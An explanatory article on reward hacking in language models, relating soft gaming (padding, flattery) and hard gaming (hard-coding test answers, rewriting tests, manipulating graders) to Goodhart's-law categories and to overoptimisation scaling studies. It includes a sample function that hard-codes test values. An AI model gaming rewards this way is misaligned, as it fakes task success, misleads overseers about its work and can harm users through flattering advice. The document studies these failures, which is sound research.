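# Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects in soft and hard reward gaming

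## What are soft and hard reward gaming?

Reward gaming, more often called reward hacking, is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score in training without delivering what its designers wanted the score to measure. Language models do it in two quite different-looking ways. They may give answers that are longer, more flattering and more confident than they should be. They may also beat an automatic check outright, for example by writing a program that returns the answers in the test file or by editing the test file itself. Writers on AI often explain both with Goodhart's law, an old warning about measures that become targets, and a 2018 taxonomy of the law seems to offer a separate category for each. How the training works largely determines whether those categories explain the difference or only rename it.

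### Training on a score

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that received higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how this applies to language models. The action is a whole response to a prompt, and the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses. Training samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model is already fluent before this stage, so much of the training consists of making rare good behaviour more common.

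The true goal, V, is what the designers want from an output, such as sound advice or a working program. Nobody can measure V directly for millions of responses, so training raises a proxy, U, which is a score that a machine can easily produce. The error is X = U − V. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines this gap with the opposite sign. It reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where optimisation moves probability towards outputs that raise the proxy while the true objective gets worse. This definition excludes responses that score higher than they deserve but are no worse than what the model wrote before.

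### A learned score and a programmed one

Much of what people want from a chatbot has no answer key. For qualities such as clarity or helpfulness, developers collect comparisons: a judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A learned reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, which developers fit to many thousands of these choices. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the chance that the judge picks response y₁ over response y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

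P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

where x is the prompt and r is the score. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88. Fitting adjusts the network until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Since only differences count, adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and U and V have to share a scale before X = U − V means anything. The network also picks up whatever predicts the choices. If judges tended to choose the longer of two answers, for good reasons or bad, length can come to earn score.

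Other tasks do have an answer key, or something close to one. A verifier is a program that passes or fails an output, and the usual reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and writes its final answer in a marked box. A short script extracts the number and compares it with 77, so the result doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. In another, the model writes a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and the reward is 1 only if all three results are right. Some setups give partial credit for passing some of the tests.

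One training run can use both signals. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes rule-based rewards for mathematics, coding and logic, and reward models for general requests. A language model judged the response pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model, rating each pair four times with the responses in random order. The team matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the 66,000 pairs to make the reward model less likely to favour longer responses. It did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking when training against them at scale. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement-learning stage, because using them for longer risked more reward hacking.

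Researchers disagree about whether verifiers are the safer signal. Lambert writes that most setups for mathematics and code go without a learned reward model because models in these domains are robust to over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues question such confidence. They argue that a verifier is objective but narrow, because rewarding only the checkable end result leaves room for guessed answers and invented reasoning. Both views may be partly right. Persuasive wording can't change the result of a unit test, but a wrong output that happens to pass, a false positive, gets the full reward.

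### How far the policy has moved

To compare experiments, researchers need a measure of how strongly the policy has been optimised. They usually use KL divergence, which is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x, where the responses are drawn from the optimised policy π and π₀ is the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to π₀, though Lambert notes that many builders of reasoning models have dropped this penalty.

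Best-of-n applies optimization pressure without any training by drawing n responses from the starting policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the resulting KL divergence from the starting policy above by log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The true divergence can be lower, and in examples in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) it levels off as n grows, because nearly every batch of draws eventually includes the top-scoring response.

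### Defining the two kinds of gaming

Soft gaming means raising the score by shifting the style or emphasis of outputs that still attempt the task. Suppose someone sends a chatbot the budget for a café and asks whether to go ahead. A useful reply needs only two sentences to explain that the rent is higher than the expected takings and advise against opening. The gamed reply praises the idea, discusses location, branding and menu under separate headings, and mentions the rent in the fourth paragraph as something to keep an eye on. The advice is still there, though hard to find, and a judge comparing the two replies quickly might well pick the longer one.

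Hard gaming means raising the score by an output that satisfies the check without doing the task. The three Fibonacci tests above admit a very short solution:

```
def fib(n):
    return {0: 0, 1: 1, 10: 55}.get(n, 0)
```

This function passes every test and earns the full reward, but it hard-codes the values that the tests check instead of computing Fibonacci numbers. For n = 7, it returns 0 when the correct answer is 13. Rewriting the tests so that they always pass would earn the same reward with even less effort.

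A rough way to tell soft from hard reward gaming is to remove whatever earns the undeserved score. The café reply still contains an answer without its padding and praise, while the function returns 0 for every input once its stored values are gone.

The reward signal is deliberately left out of both definitions. If soft gaming meant any gaming of a reward model and hard gaming meant any gaming of a verifier, the claim that the two signals produce different behaviour would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

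The usual pairing of soft gaming with learned rewards and hard gaming with coded rewards has exceptions. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that pools cases from eleven public datasets, sorts reward hacking by what the model does, with separate categories for style gaming, flattery, hardcoded answers and tampering with the reward code. One of its examples is a recommendation letter whose score depends partly on how often positive words occur. The model adds superlatives but no evidence. This is soft gaming because the model still writes a letter, but a simple word count is enough to reward it. Conversely, Wang and colleagues list manipulation of the judge among the ways to game learned reward models and language-model graders. A response that persuades a grader to give it full marks without answering the question is hard gaming of a learned reward.

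Such crossings may well be the exception. In their overview, Wang and colleagues give preference-based training as the typical setting for padding and flattery, and coding agents and tool use as typical settings for rewritten tests. They summarise where researchers have reported each behaviour but don't count cases, and researchers tend to look for padding in chatbots and for edited tests in coding agents. Still, the association is strong enough to need an explanation.

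Some outputs are hard to classify as soft or hard gaming. A model that endorses a user's mistaken belief to please them has still addressed the question, so this is soft gaming, though only just. Another borderline case is a function that works correctly for most inputs but stores the answer to the one test it would otherwise fail. A right answer with invented working is harder to classify, because the classification depends on whether the designers wanted the working or only the answer. The terms "soft" and "hard" do not describe degrees of harm, since flattering agreement with a bad medical decision can do far more damage than a fake Fibonacci function.

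### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation, and each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. This history comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, apparently by the British economist Charles Goodhart. It dates the law to a remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975.

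Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote Goodhart's original sentence, which warns that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it in order to control something. The shorter version that most people know came later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, and FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference entry for researchers, gives her version, in which a measure that people turn into a target "ceases to be a good measure".

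Goodhart's sentence is about the collapse of a relationship between quantities, whereas Strathern's is about the usefulness of a measure, which could decline considerably even if the relationship only weakened. Neither gives a mechanism. The blog account calls Goodhart's original a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Calling a padded answer or a faked function "an instance of Goodhart's law" therefore places it in a very broad category without explaining its cause.

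### A label or an explanation?

Manheim and Garrabrant tried to supply the mechanisms missing from Goodhart's law by dividing it into categories. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches a region where the old relation between the proxy and the true goal no longer holds. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal exploits the proxy. In causal Goodhart, the proxy is raised in a way that bypasses the true goal. In a common reading for language models, soft gaming is regressional and hard gaming is extremal or adversarial.

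The match between soft gaming and regressional Goodhart, and between hard gaming and extremal Goodhart, is looser than it seems. A padded answer looks like a decent answer that got lucky with the judge, which is roughly what selection for error would produce. An edited test looks like a break with everything the designers had seen when they decided to trust the tests, or else like the work of an opponent. But Wang and colleagues attribute padding and flattery, among other failures, to strong optimisation that pushes the policy into regions the evaluator's training data barely covered, where surface features dominate the score. That is an extremal account of soft gaming, which contradicts the regressional reading. If informed people can classify the same padded answer differently, the categories need a test beyond whether they sound right.

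A label explains an observation if it predicts something that nobody used in applying the label. A diagnosis of malaria explains a fever because it implies parasites in the blood and recovery on particular drugs, neither of which the thermometer showed. A diagnosis of pyrexia doesn't explain the fever, because "pyrexia" is a Greek-derived word for fever and predicts nothing further.

By this standard the taxonomy can easily fail. A hard-gamed output, by definition, satisfies the check without doing the task. Saying that the relation between proxy and true goal has broken down in that output only repeats the definition, so calling the case extremal on that ground alone adds no information. It is just as circular to call padding regressional because it seems mild and then report that regressional failures are mild.

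The Goodhart categories imply predictions about reward gaming that could prove wrong. The simplest regressional model in Manheim and Garrabrant sets the proxy equal to the true goal plus random noise that follows a bell curve. In that model, stricter selection on the proxy still raises the true goal on average, but by less than the score suggests. If padding and flattery are regressional in this way, true quality should keep rising, or at worst level off, however far the policy moves from its starting point. An experimenter can check this with a more accurate judge, and can recognise padded replies without knowing the result. An extremal diagnosis implies that quality follows the score up to some point and then diverges from it, so measurements taken before that point give little warning. An adversarial diagnosis implies that gaming should depend on what the policy can learn about the check,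 and should change when the designers hide or alter the check.

Even a correct prediction may not be enough to justify using the Goodhart taxonomy, because a plain description of the flaw may support the same prediction. For example, knowing that a reward model scores long answers too highly is enough to predict longer answers and suggest a repair. A Goodhart category has to add something correct that the plain description leaves out.

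## What do regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart mean?

The taxonomy began as a 2017 blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. He and David Manheim expanded it into a paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), which announced the expanded version, describes "(at least) four different mechanisms" by which proxies fail when people optimise for them. Manheim and Garrabrant don't claim that the list is complete, and they expect the mechanisms to often occur together.

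Garrabrant's post illustrates all four categories with the example of a scout who picks tall people because they tend to be good at basketball. Height helps, but the tallest person in a crowd is rarely the best player in it, which is regressional Goodhart. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, so choosing him would be extremal Goodhart. Someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow is making the causal Goodhart mistake. If players find out that the scout selects by height, they may lie about theirs, which is adversarial Goodhart.

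In the paper's more formal version of these ideas, the world can be in many states, each with a true value V and a score U. Whoever does the optimising, called the "regulator", can see only U. The regulator keeps the states whose score reaches some threshold, and optimises harder by raising the threshold. For a language model, each possible output can be treated as a state, and best-of-n then works much like a threshold that rises with n. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between V and U to collapse. This definition doesn't require V to fall, so a case in which the designers get more and more of what they want can still count.

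### Regressional Goodhart

The model for regressional Goodhart is U = V + X, where the error X is noise that follows a bell curve and is independent of V. An output can earn a high score by being good or by being lucky, and the highest scorers are usually both. Selecting for U therefore also selects for X.

Suppose that V and X both average zero, that V has a variance of 1, and that X has a variance of 0.25. The variance of U is then 1.25, and the expected true value of an output with score u is

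E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = 0.8u

An output that scores 3 has an expected true value of 2.4, and the other 0.6 is luck. At a score of 4, the expected true value is 3.2 and the luck is 0.8. The shortfall grows with the score, but the expected true value keeps rising too, so the designers would never do better by stopping at a lower score. The true values of individual outputs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of about 0.45 at every score.

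Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show in what sense this is a collapse. For bell curves, the correlation between U and V among outputs above a threshold goes to zero as the threshold rises, even though the expected V keeps rising without limit. They call this the "benign" form of the law. In the example above, the correlation is about 0.89 over all outputs but only about 0.52 among those that score more than 3. The scores of these top outputs are close together, so noise accounts for much more of their order. The proxy is therefore a poor guide to which of them is best, but it was still useful for selecting them from the rest.

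Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the error is unrelated to the true goal. If the two have covariance C, the slope of 0.8 becomes

(Var(V) + C) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2C)

With C = 0.25, the slope falls to 0.71, because good outputs now also tend to be overrated and error makes up a larger share of the score. The slope stays positive as long as the error varies less than the true goal, which is the case they analyse. If the error varies more, the slope can turn negative. With Var(X) = 4 and C = −1.5, it is −0.25, so true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. A bell curve alone therefore doesn't guarantee the reassuring result. The result still depends on the bell curve, however, because *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that power-law error with a thicker tail than the true goal can make optimisation harmful.

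Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact proxy also selects for its error. A designer who knows the variances can multiply each score by 0.8 to avoid overestimating the winner, but the ranking doesn't change, so the same output wins. Selecting a better output requires a proxy with less error. *Building less-flawed metrics* suggests combining several measures, and notes that adding a measure can sometimes help even if it correlates less well with the goal. Averaging two proxies with independent errors, each of variance 0.25, halves the error variance and raises the slope from 0.8 to 0.89. Averaging doesn't correct the error if both proxies overrate the same feature.

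### Extremal Goodhart

In the regressional model, a line fitted to ordinary outputs also fits exceptional ones. Extremal Goodhart covers cases where it doesn't, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

In model insufficiency, the designers have simplified the relationship or had too little data to find its true form. The error then depends on the state, and is small where they gathered their observations and large elsewhere. The paper's machine learning example is a model that leaves out a polynomial's higher-order terms because they are tiny in the observed range.

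Suppose that an explanation containing k examples has a true value of V = k − k²/20, and that the designers have only seen explanations with up to two examples. The number of examples, U = k, seems a good proxy in that range, since it gives 2 where the true value is 1.8. At ten examples, the proxy gives 10, but the true value peaks at 5. At twenty, the true value is back to zero. The gap is not due to chance, and a designer with a wider range of explanations to study could have found the right formula.

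In a change of regime, the designers may have learned the relationship perfectly within the observed range, but a different one holds outside it. The paper gives a piecewise formula:

V = U + x, where U ≤ a
V = U + y, where U > a

One of its examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Up to that limit, measured wind speed predicts damage well, but in stronger winds the same reading corresponds to more damage.

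Under this formula, the true value can fall and then recover as optimisation continues. Suppose x and y are constants, with x = 0, y = −5 and a = 3. The true value rises with the score U until both reach 3, then drops to −2. From there it again rises point for point with the score, and it passes its old peak once U exceeds 8. The extremal label alone therefore implies that data from below a are no guide to what happens above it, but not that quality keeps falling under further optimisation.

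Garrabrant's post has another example, in which the trouble comes from a limit on what is possible. V and U follow a correlated bell-curve distribution, except that a boundary cuts it off and no outputs exist beyond. For a version with numbers, give U and V a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.8, and make the boundary a circle of radius 5 around the average output. Then draw n outputs and keep the one with the highest score:

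| Outputs drawn | Typical top score U | Expected true value V |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 million | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Without limit | 5 | 0 |

The first row is what you would predict from the correlation alone, 0.8 × 3. Further out, the circle limits V. The highest score is at the rightmost point of the circle, where V is zero, and near that point U can increase only if V decreases.

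An experimenter who stopped at 500 draws would see a textbook regressional effect. Even at 10,000 draws, true quality has only levelled off, and the correlation over all outputs has barely changed because almost none of them lie near the edge. By the best-of-n bound, the divergence from the starting policy is at most about 8 nats at 10,000 draws and 17 at 100 million. A study that covers only the first part of this range can't rule out extremal Goodhart in the rest.

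The remedies in Garrabrant's post are quantilisation and regularisation. A quantiliser picks at random from the top few per cent of outputs, as ranked by the proxy, instead of taking the top-ranked one. If the proxy overrates ordinary outputs by c on average and underrates none, then a random pick from the top 1 per cent is overrated by at most 100c on average, however the errors are spread. In the circle example, such a pick has an expected true value of about 2.1. That is less than the 2.7 available at the peak, but extra sampling will not push the pick towards the edge. Regularisation subtracts a penalty for moving away from familiar outputs, as the KL penalty does in training. Both methods limit how strongly the proxy is optimised, but neither corrects its flaw.

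### Causal Goodhart

Regressional and extremal Goodhart can both arise when the regulator only selects among states that would have occurred anyway, whereas causal Goodhart requires an intervention. For example, low barometer readings are correlated with storms, so someone who selects days with low readings will find many storms, but moving the needle to a low reading won't cause one.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three interventions of this kind:

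- **Shared cause.** Something else drives both the proxy and the true goal, and the regulator pushes it as far as it will go. In the paper's example, pupils sit two tests whose results correlate, and a teacher trains them in general test-taking skills. Results on both tests may well improve. But the skill has stopped separating one pupil from another, so a pupil's result on one test now reveals less about the other.
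- **Intermediary.** The true goal affects the proxy through some middle step, and the regulator acts on that step. Understanding a subject leads to correct exam answers, which lead to a good mark. Handing out the answers beforehand raises the mark and leaves the understanding where it was.
- **Metric manipulation.** The regulator sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who alters the grades.

These models differ in what happens to the true goal, V. With an intermediary or a manipulated metric, V stays flat however high U climbs. With a shared cause, V improves until the cause reaches its limit, and raising U by other means does not improve V. In regressional Goodhart, by contrast, V rises steadily. These failures can occur even when the regulator is not mistaken about anything. Someone with a perfect model of the wind can still build so many windmills that they slow it down, so the old relationship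 between place and wind speed no longer holds.

In principle, one can detect causal Goodhart by comparing outputs that score highly without intervention to outputs that someone has pushed to the same score. If the first are good and the second are not, the intervention caused the difference. Garrabrant accordingly advises being careful about inferring causes from correlations, and experimenting where possible. The comparison is less clean for language models, because a sampled output can itself contain an intervention. If the starting policy occasionally writes a command that edits the test file, best-of-n will find that output without any training.

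### A cause that the designers overlooked

Mistakes about causes can do damage even when nobody intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a case they call an "ignored additional cause", in which the score depends on the true goal and also on something else, Y, that the designers left out:

U ~ Normal(V + Y, σ²)

Suppose a score is meant to track the accuracy of an answer but also rises with the number of headings, Y. In the paper, the category of this flaw depends on how Y is distributed and how it enters the score. If Y follows the same kind of distribution as the noise the designers already assumed, the result is a stronger regressional Goodhart effect. In the earlier example, an overlooked cause with a variance of 0.75 would lower the slope from 0.8 to 0.5, so an output scoring 4 would have an expected true value of 2.0 instead of 3.2. If Y follows some other distribution, for example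 because most answers have two or three headings and a few have forty, the effect is extremal, through model insufficiency. If Y enters the score non-linearly, the flaw is classed as a change of regime.

This makes the boundary between regressional and extremal Goodhart depend on the outputs as much as on the proxy. Training changes how often the policy writes headings, so it changes the distribution of Y. A reward model that gives extra reward for headings could therefore show regressional Goodhart on the starting policy and extremal Goodhart a few thousand steps later, even though the reward model hasn't changed. This also helps explain why informed people can put the same padded answer in different categories, since they may agree about the flaw but have different amounts of optimisation in mind.

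### Adversarial Goodhart

The remaining category, adversarial Goodhart, involves an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by whether the agent is simply pursuing its own ends or responding to an incentive the regulator created.

They connect the first situation with Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell. He warned that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". In the paper's model, the regulator has the usual imperfect proxy, and the agent, who knows what it is, chooses a metric of its own:

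U = V + X
U_A = V_A × X

where V_A is the agent's goal. The multiplication looks strange until one follows it through a case. A company hires the applicants with the best CVs, and the score of a CV reflects ability (V) and polish (X). A recruitment agency wants its own clients to get the jobs. It can't change anybody's ability, but it decides which applications to forward. Let V_A be +1 for clients and −1 for everyone else, and let X be +1 for a polished CV and −1 for a rough one. The agency forwards the applications for which the product is +1, meaning polished CVs from clients and rough CVs from everyone else.

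If half the CVs in each group are polished, clients make up the same share of the forwarded applications as of all applicants, and the agency looks impartial. When the company then selects for high scores, it necessarily also selects for polish, which is the regressional Goodhart effect. Every polished CV in the pile belongs to a client, so even fairly weak selection by the company favours the agency's clients. The scheme depends on the agency knowing that polish counts, which is why Garrabrant proposes in his post to keep the proxy secret, though he doubts that secrecy would work against a superintelligent adversary.

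The second situation is the cobra effect, in which the regulator pays for the proxy. The agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric:

V_A (after) = V_A (before) + U

The name comes from a story about British India, where officials offered a bounty for dead cobras and people supposedly bred cobras to collect it. In the paper's terms, the breeders found an ignored additional cause. Before the bounty made breeding profitable, nobody bred cobras, so a dead cobra meant one fewer in the wild and the officials had no reason to think about breeding. The paper classes this as causal Goodhart carried out by an agent. It also allows for a version without such an intervention, in which the agent only selects harder on the regulator's metric, causing extremal effects or worsening regressional ones.

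The story is probably false. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces it to an allegation that a newspaper reported but doubted in 1873, after Madras had paid for more than 1.25 million dead snakes in a year. The society found no record from the time of a breeding operation or a prosecution. When the Bombay government consulted naturalists in 1887, they called breeding for the reward "highly improbable". Manheim and Garrabrant call the story a "supposed situation", and their model doesn't depend on it.

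The cobra formula nearly describes reinforcement learning, with the developers as the regulator and the reward as the bounty, but it does not specify the agent's original goal. If a policy had no goal before training, the formula would make U its only goal, and its conflict with the developers would come entirely from the error in their proxy. Whether such a policy counts as an agent with a different goal is partly a matter of definition.

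Adversarial Goodhart also differs in kind from the other categories. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that an agent can do damage by creating extremal effects, worsening regressional ones or intervening causally. "Adversarial" therefore identifies who applies the pressure, while the other names describe how the score and the true goal diverge. For example, the paper classifies a teacher's altering of grades as causal Goodhart when the teacher is the regulator, but the same act is adversarial when someone else is judging the teacher by those grades. Gaming can thus belong to two categories at once, and evidence for one need not count against the other.

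### What each category predicts

The predictions below follow from the simple models, so the regressional row assumes bell-curve noise independent of the true goal. The remedies come from Garrabrant's post.

| Category | True quality as the proxy rises | Does the effect vanish under selection without intervention? | Does it need an agent with its own goal? | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
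| Regressional | Keeps rising, by a constant fraction of the rise in score | No | No | A tighter proxy |
| Extremal | Follows the score at first, then departs from it and may fall | No | No | Quantilisation or regularisation |
| Causal | Stays flat, or stops improving once a shared cause reaches its limit | Yes | No | Checking by experiment that raising the proxy raises the true goal |
| Adversarial | Depends on the mechanism the agent uses and on what it knows about the proxy | Not always, since an agent can work by selection alone | Yes | Secrecy about the proxy |

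## What happens to true quality as a policy is optimised against a learned reward model?

Regressional Goodhart in its simplest form predicts that true quality keeps rising with the proxy score, whereas extremal Goodhart allows it to rise and then fall. Finding out which happens requires a very large number of quality judgements at many levels of optimisation, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a second reward model in place of human judges. Several later studies copied their design.

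### A stand-in for human judgement

The gold reward, which stood in for true quality, came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work on following instructions. The main policy, a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

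They then optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold reward, which they did not use in the optimisation. To make the two scores comparable, they rescaled them and set the starting policy's average to zero. On average, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell, which they call overoptimisation.

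One of their examples is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. A small proxy with 12 million parameters picked the answers:

| Outputs drawn | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled remark about clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

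Single questions are much noisier than the averages, and on this one the gold reward doesn't decline at the end. In the last row, the sponge is the right answer, but the gold model rates the pothole higher. The gold model is only a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment can't detect gaming that raises both models' scores. If the gold model also overrates padding, for example, the experiment counts padding as true quality. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is this gap between the labels and what people actually want.

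### Two laws for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues plot the gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves roughly like a distance. They found that one formula fits best-of-n and another fits reinforcement learning:

R = d(a − b d)  for best-of-n

R = d(a − b log d)  for reinforcement learning

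The coefficients a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly the gains fade.

In best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward curve is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at a²/4b when d = a/2b. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws. At d = 5, which corresponds to 25 nats or about 200 billion draws, the gold reward is back to zero and the selected outputs are no better than a random draw.

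The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gradually. Its slope is a − b − b log d, so it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, values again invented for illustration, the gold reward peaks at about 1.8 after 20 nats and returns to zero after 148 nats.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement and for the same damage, so needing more KL before quality falls doesn't make it safer. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Their KL values for best-of-n come from the upper bound log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that this bound is accurate when every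 individual output is very improbable, as with long responses, but can overstate the distance when answers are short. Best-of-n may therefore have moved even less from the initial policy than their plots suggest.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data from up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold reward well at up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. The slope of their law for reinforcement learning becomes infinite near the starting policy, where they say the law probably doesn't hold. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

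Larger proxies had smaller values of b, and in reinforcement learning a single value of a fit all of them. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two policy sizes.

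A later proof explains why the gold reward should rise in proportion to d at best. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider a starting policy whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any policy within K nats of it, and any positive number t, the gain in average true reward is at most

K/t + tσ²/2

The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With σ = 1, the gold reward can't exceed about 1.41d, however good the reward model is. The a term therefore has an upper limit, and the proof doesn't depend on what causes the proxy's errors.

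### Reading the curve through the taxonomy

Gao and colleagues also tried to match the terms of their laws to Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and a as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute the b term mostly to extremal Goodhart, reasoning that optimisation moves outputs away from the proxy's training data.

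To see how this splits the error, suppose that in the invented best-of-n case the proxy score rises by 1.25 for each unit of d:

| d | Outputs drawn | Proxy score | Gold reward | Shortfall read as regressional | Shortfall read as extremal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 3.13 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 24 million | 5.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 6.25 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 5.00 |

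At the start, the gold reward rises by 0.8 for each point of proxy score, the same slope as in the earlier bell-curve example. When the gold reward peaks, two-thirds of the shortfall comes from the b term.

Gao and colleagues prove that the steady rise in true quality under independent bell-curve noise also holds for noise that stays within a very narrow range, but the gold reward fell in their experiments. Purely regressional error with such light tails can't explain the fall, so either the noise has some other distribution or a second mechanism, other than noise, is at work.

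Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible, but they didn't test this separately. They observe that b shrinks smoothly as the proxy reward model gets larger, and interpret this as growing robustness to unfamiliar outputs. This only weakly supports the extremal explanation, since a larger reward model could well make smaller errors of every kind.

Their examples make the assignment look even less secure, because they use answer length to illustrate two categories. For extremal Goodhart, they imagine that longer answers are always better within the training data, so the proxy rewards length without limit, even where it no longer helps. For causal Goodhart, they imagine that informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the proxy rewards length even though adding length alone improves nothing. They expect causal effects to look like regressional ones in their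 experiments. A proxy that overrates long answers could therefore contribute to the slope gap if the effect is causal, or to the b term if it is extremal. The curve alone can't show which account is right, because the experiment didn't vary length separately from informativeness.

Gao and colleagues left out adversarial Goodhart because they judged their models too weak to manipulate a proxy. They warned that the laws might break down once models could do so. Their judgement was about GPT-3 models in 2022, so it gives no reason to exclude adversarial effects in stronger models.

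### Penalties and retraining

If the decline comes from unfamiliar outputs, it should help to limit how far the policy moves or to train the reward model on the new outputs. Gao and colleagues tried limiting the policy's movement with a KL penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. It made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

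For retraining, they worked out a prediction from their law without running the experiment. Suppose developers cover a total distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh feedback for each stage. Assume that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. Each stage then earns (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and all k stages together earn

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Retraining adds b d log k to the gold reward and does not change the a term. In the invented reinforcement-learning case, covering the distance to the original peak in four stages instead of one would raise the gold reward from 1.8 to about 4.3.

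Gao and colleagues infer that retraining doesn't reduce regressional Goodhart. This inference depends heavily on the assumptions, because any term proportional to distance stays the same when the distance is divided into stages. If fresh data made the proxy less noisy, the coefficient a would change. The formula also implies unlimited gains as the number of stages, k, grows, because its slope at the origin is infinite. In the invented case, 13 stages would exceed the ceiling of 1.41d. Gao and colleagues accept that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of stages.

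Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran an experiment with four rounds of retraining. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million and proxies with 70 or 160 million. After one round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each time kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained with every method they tried.

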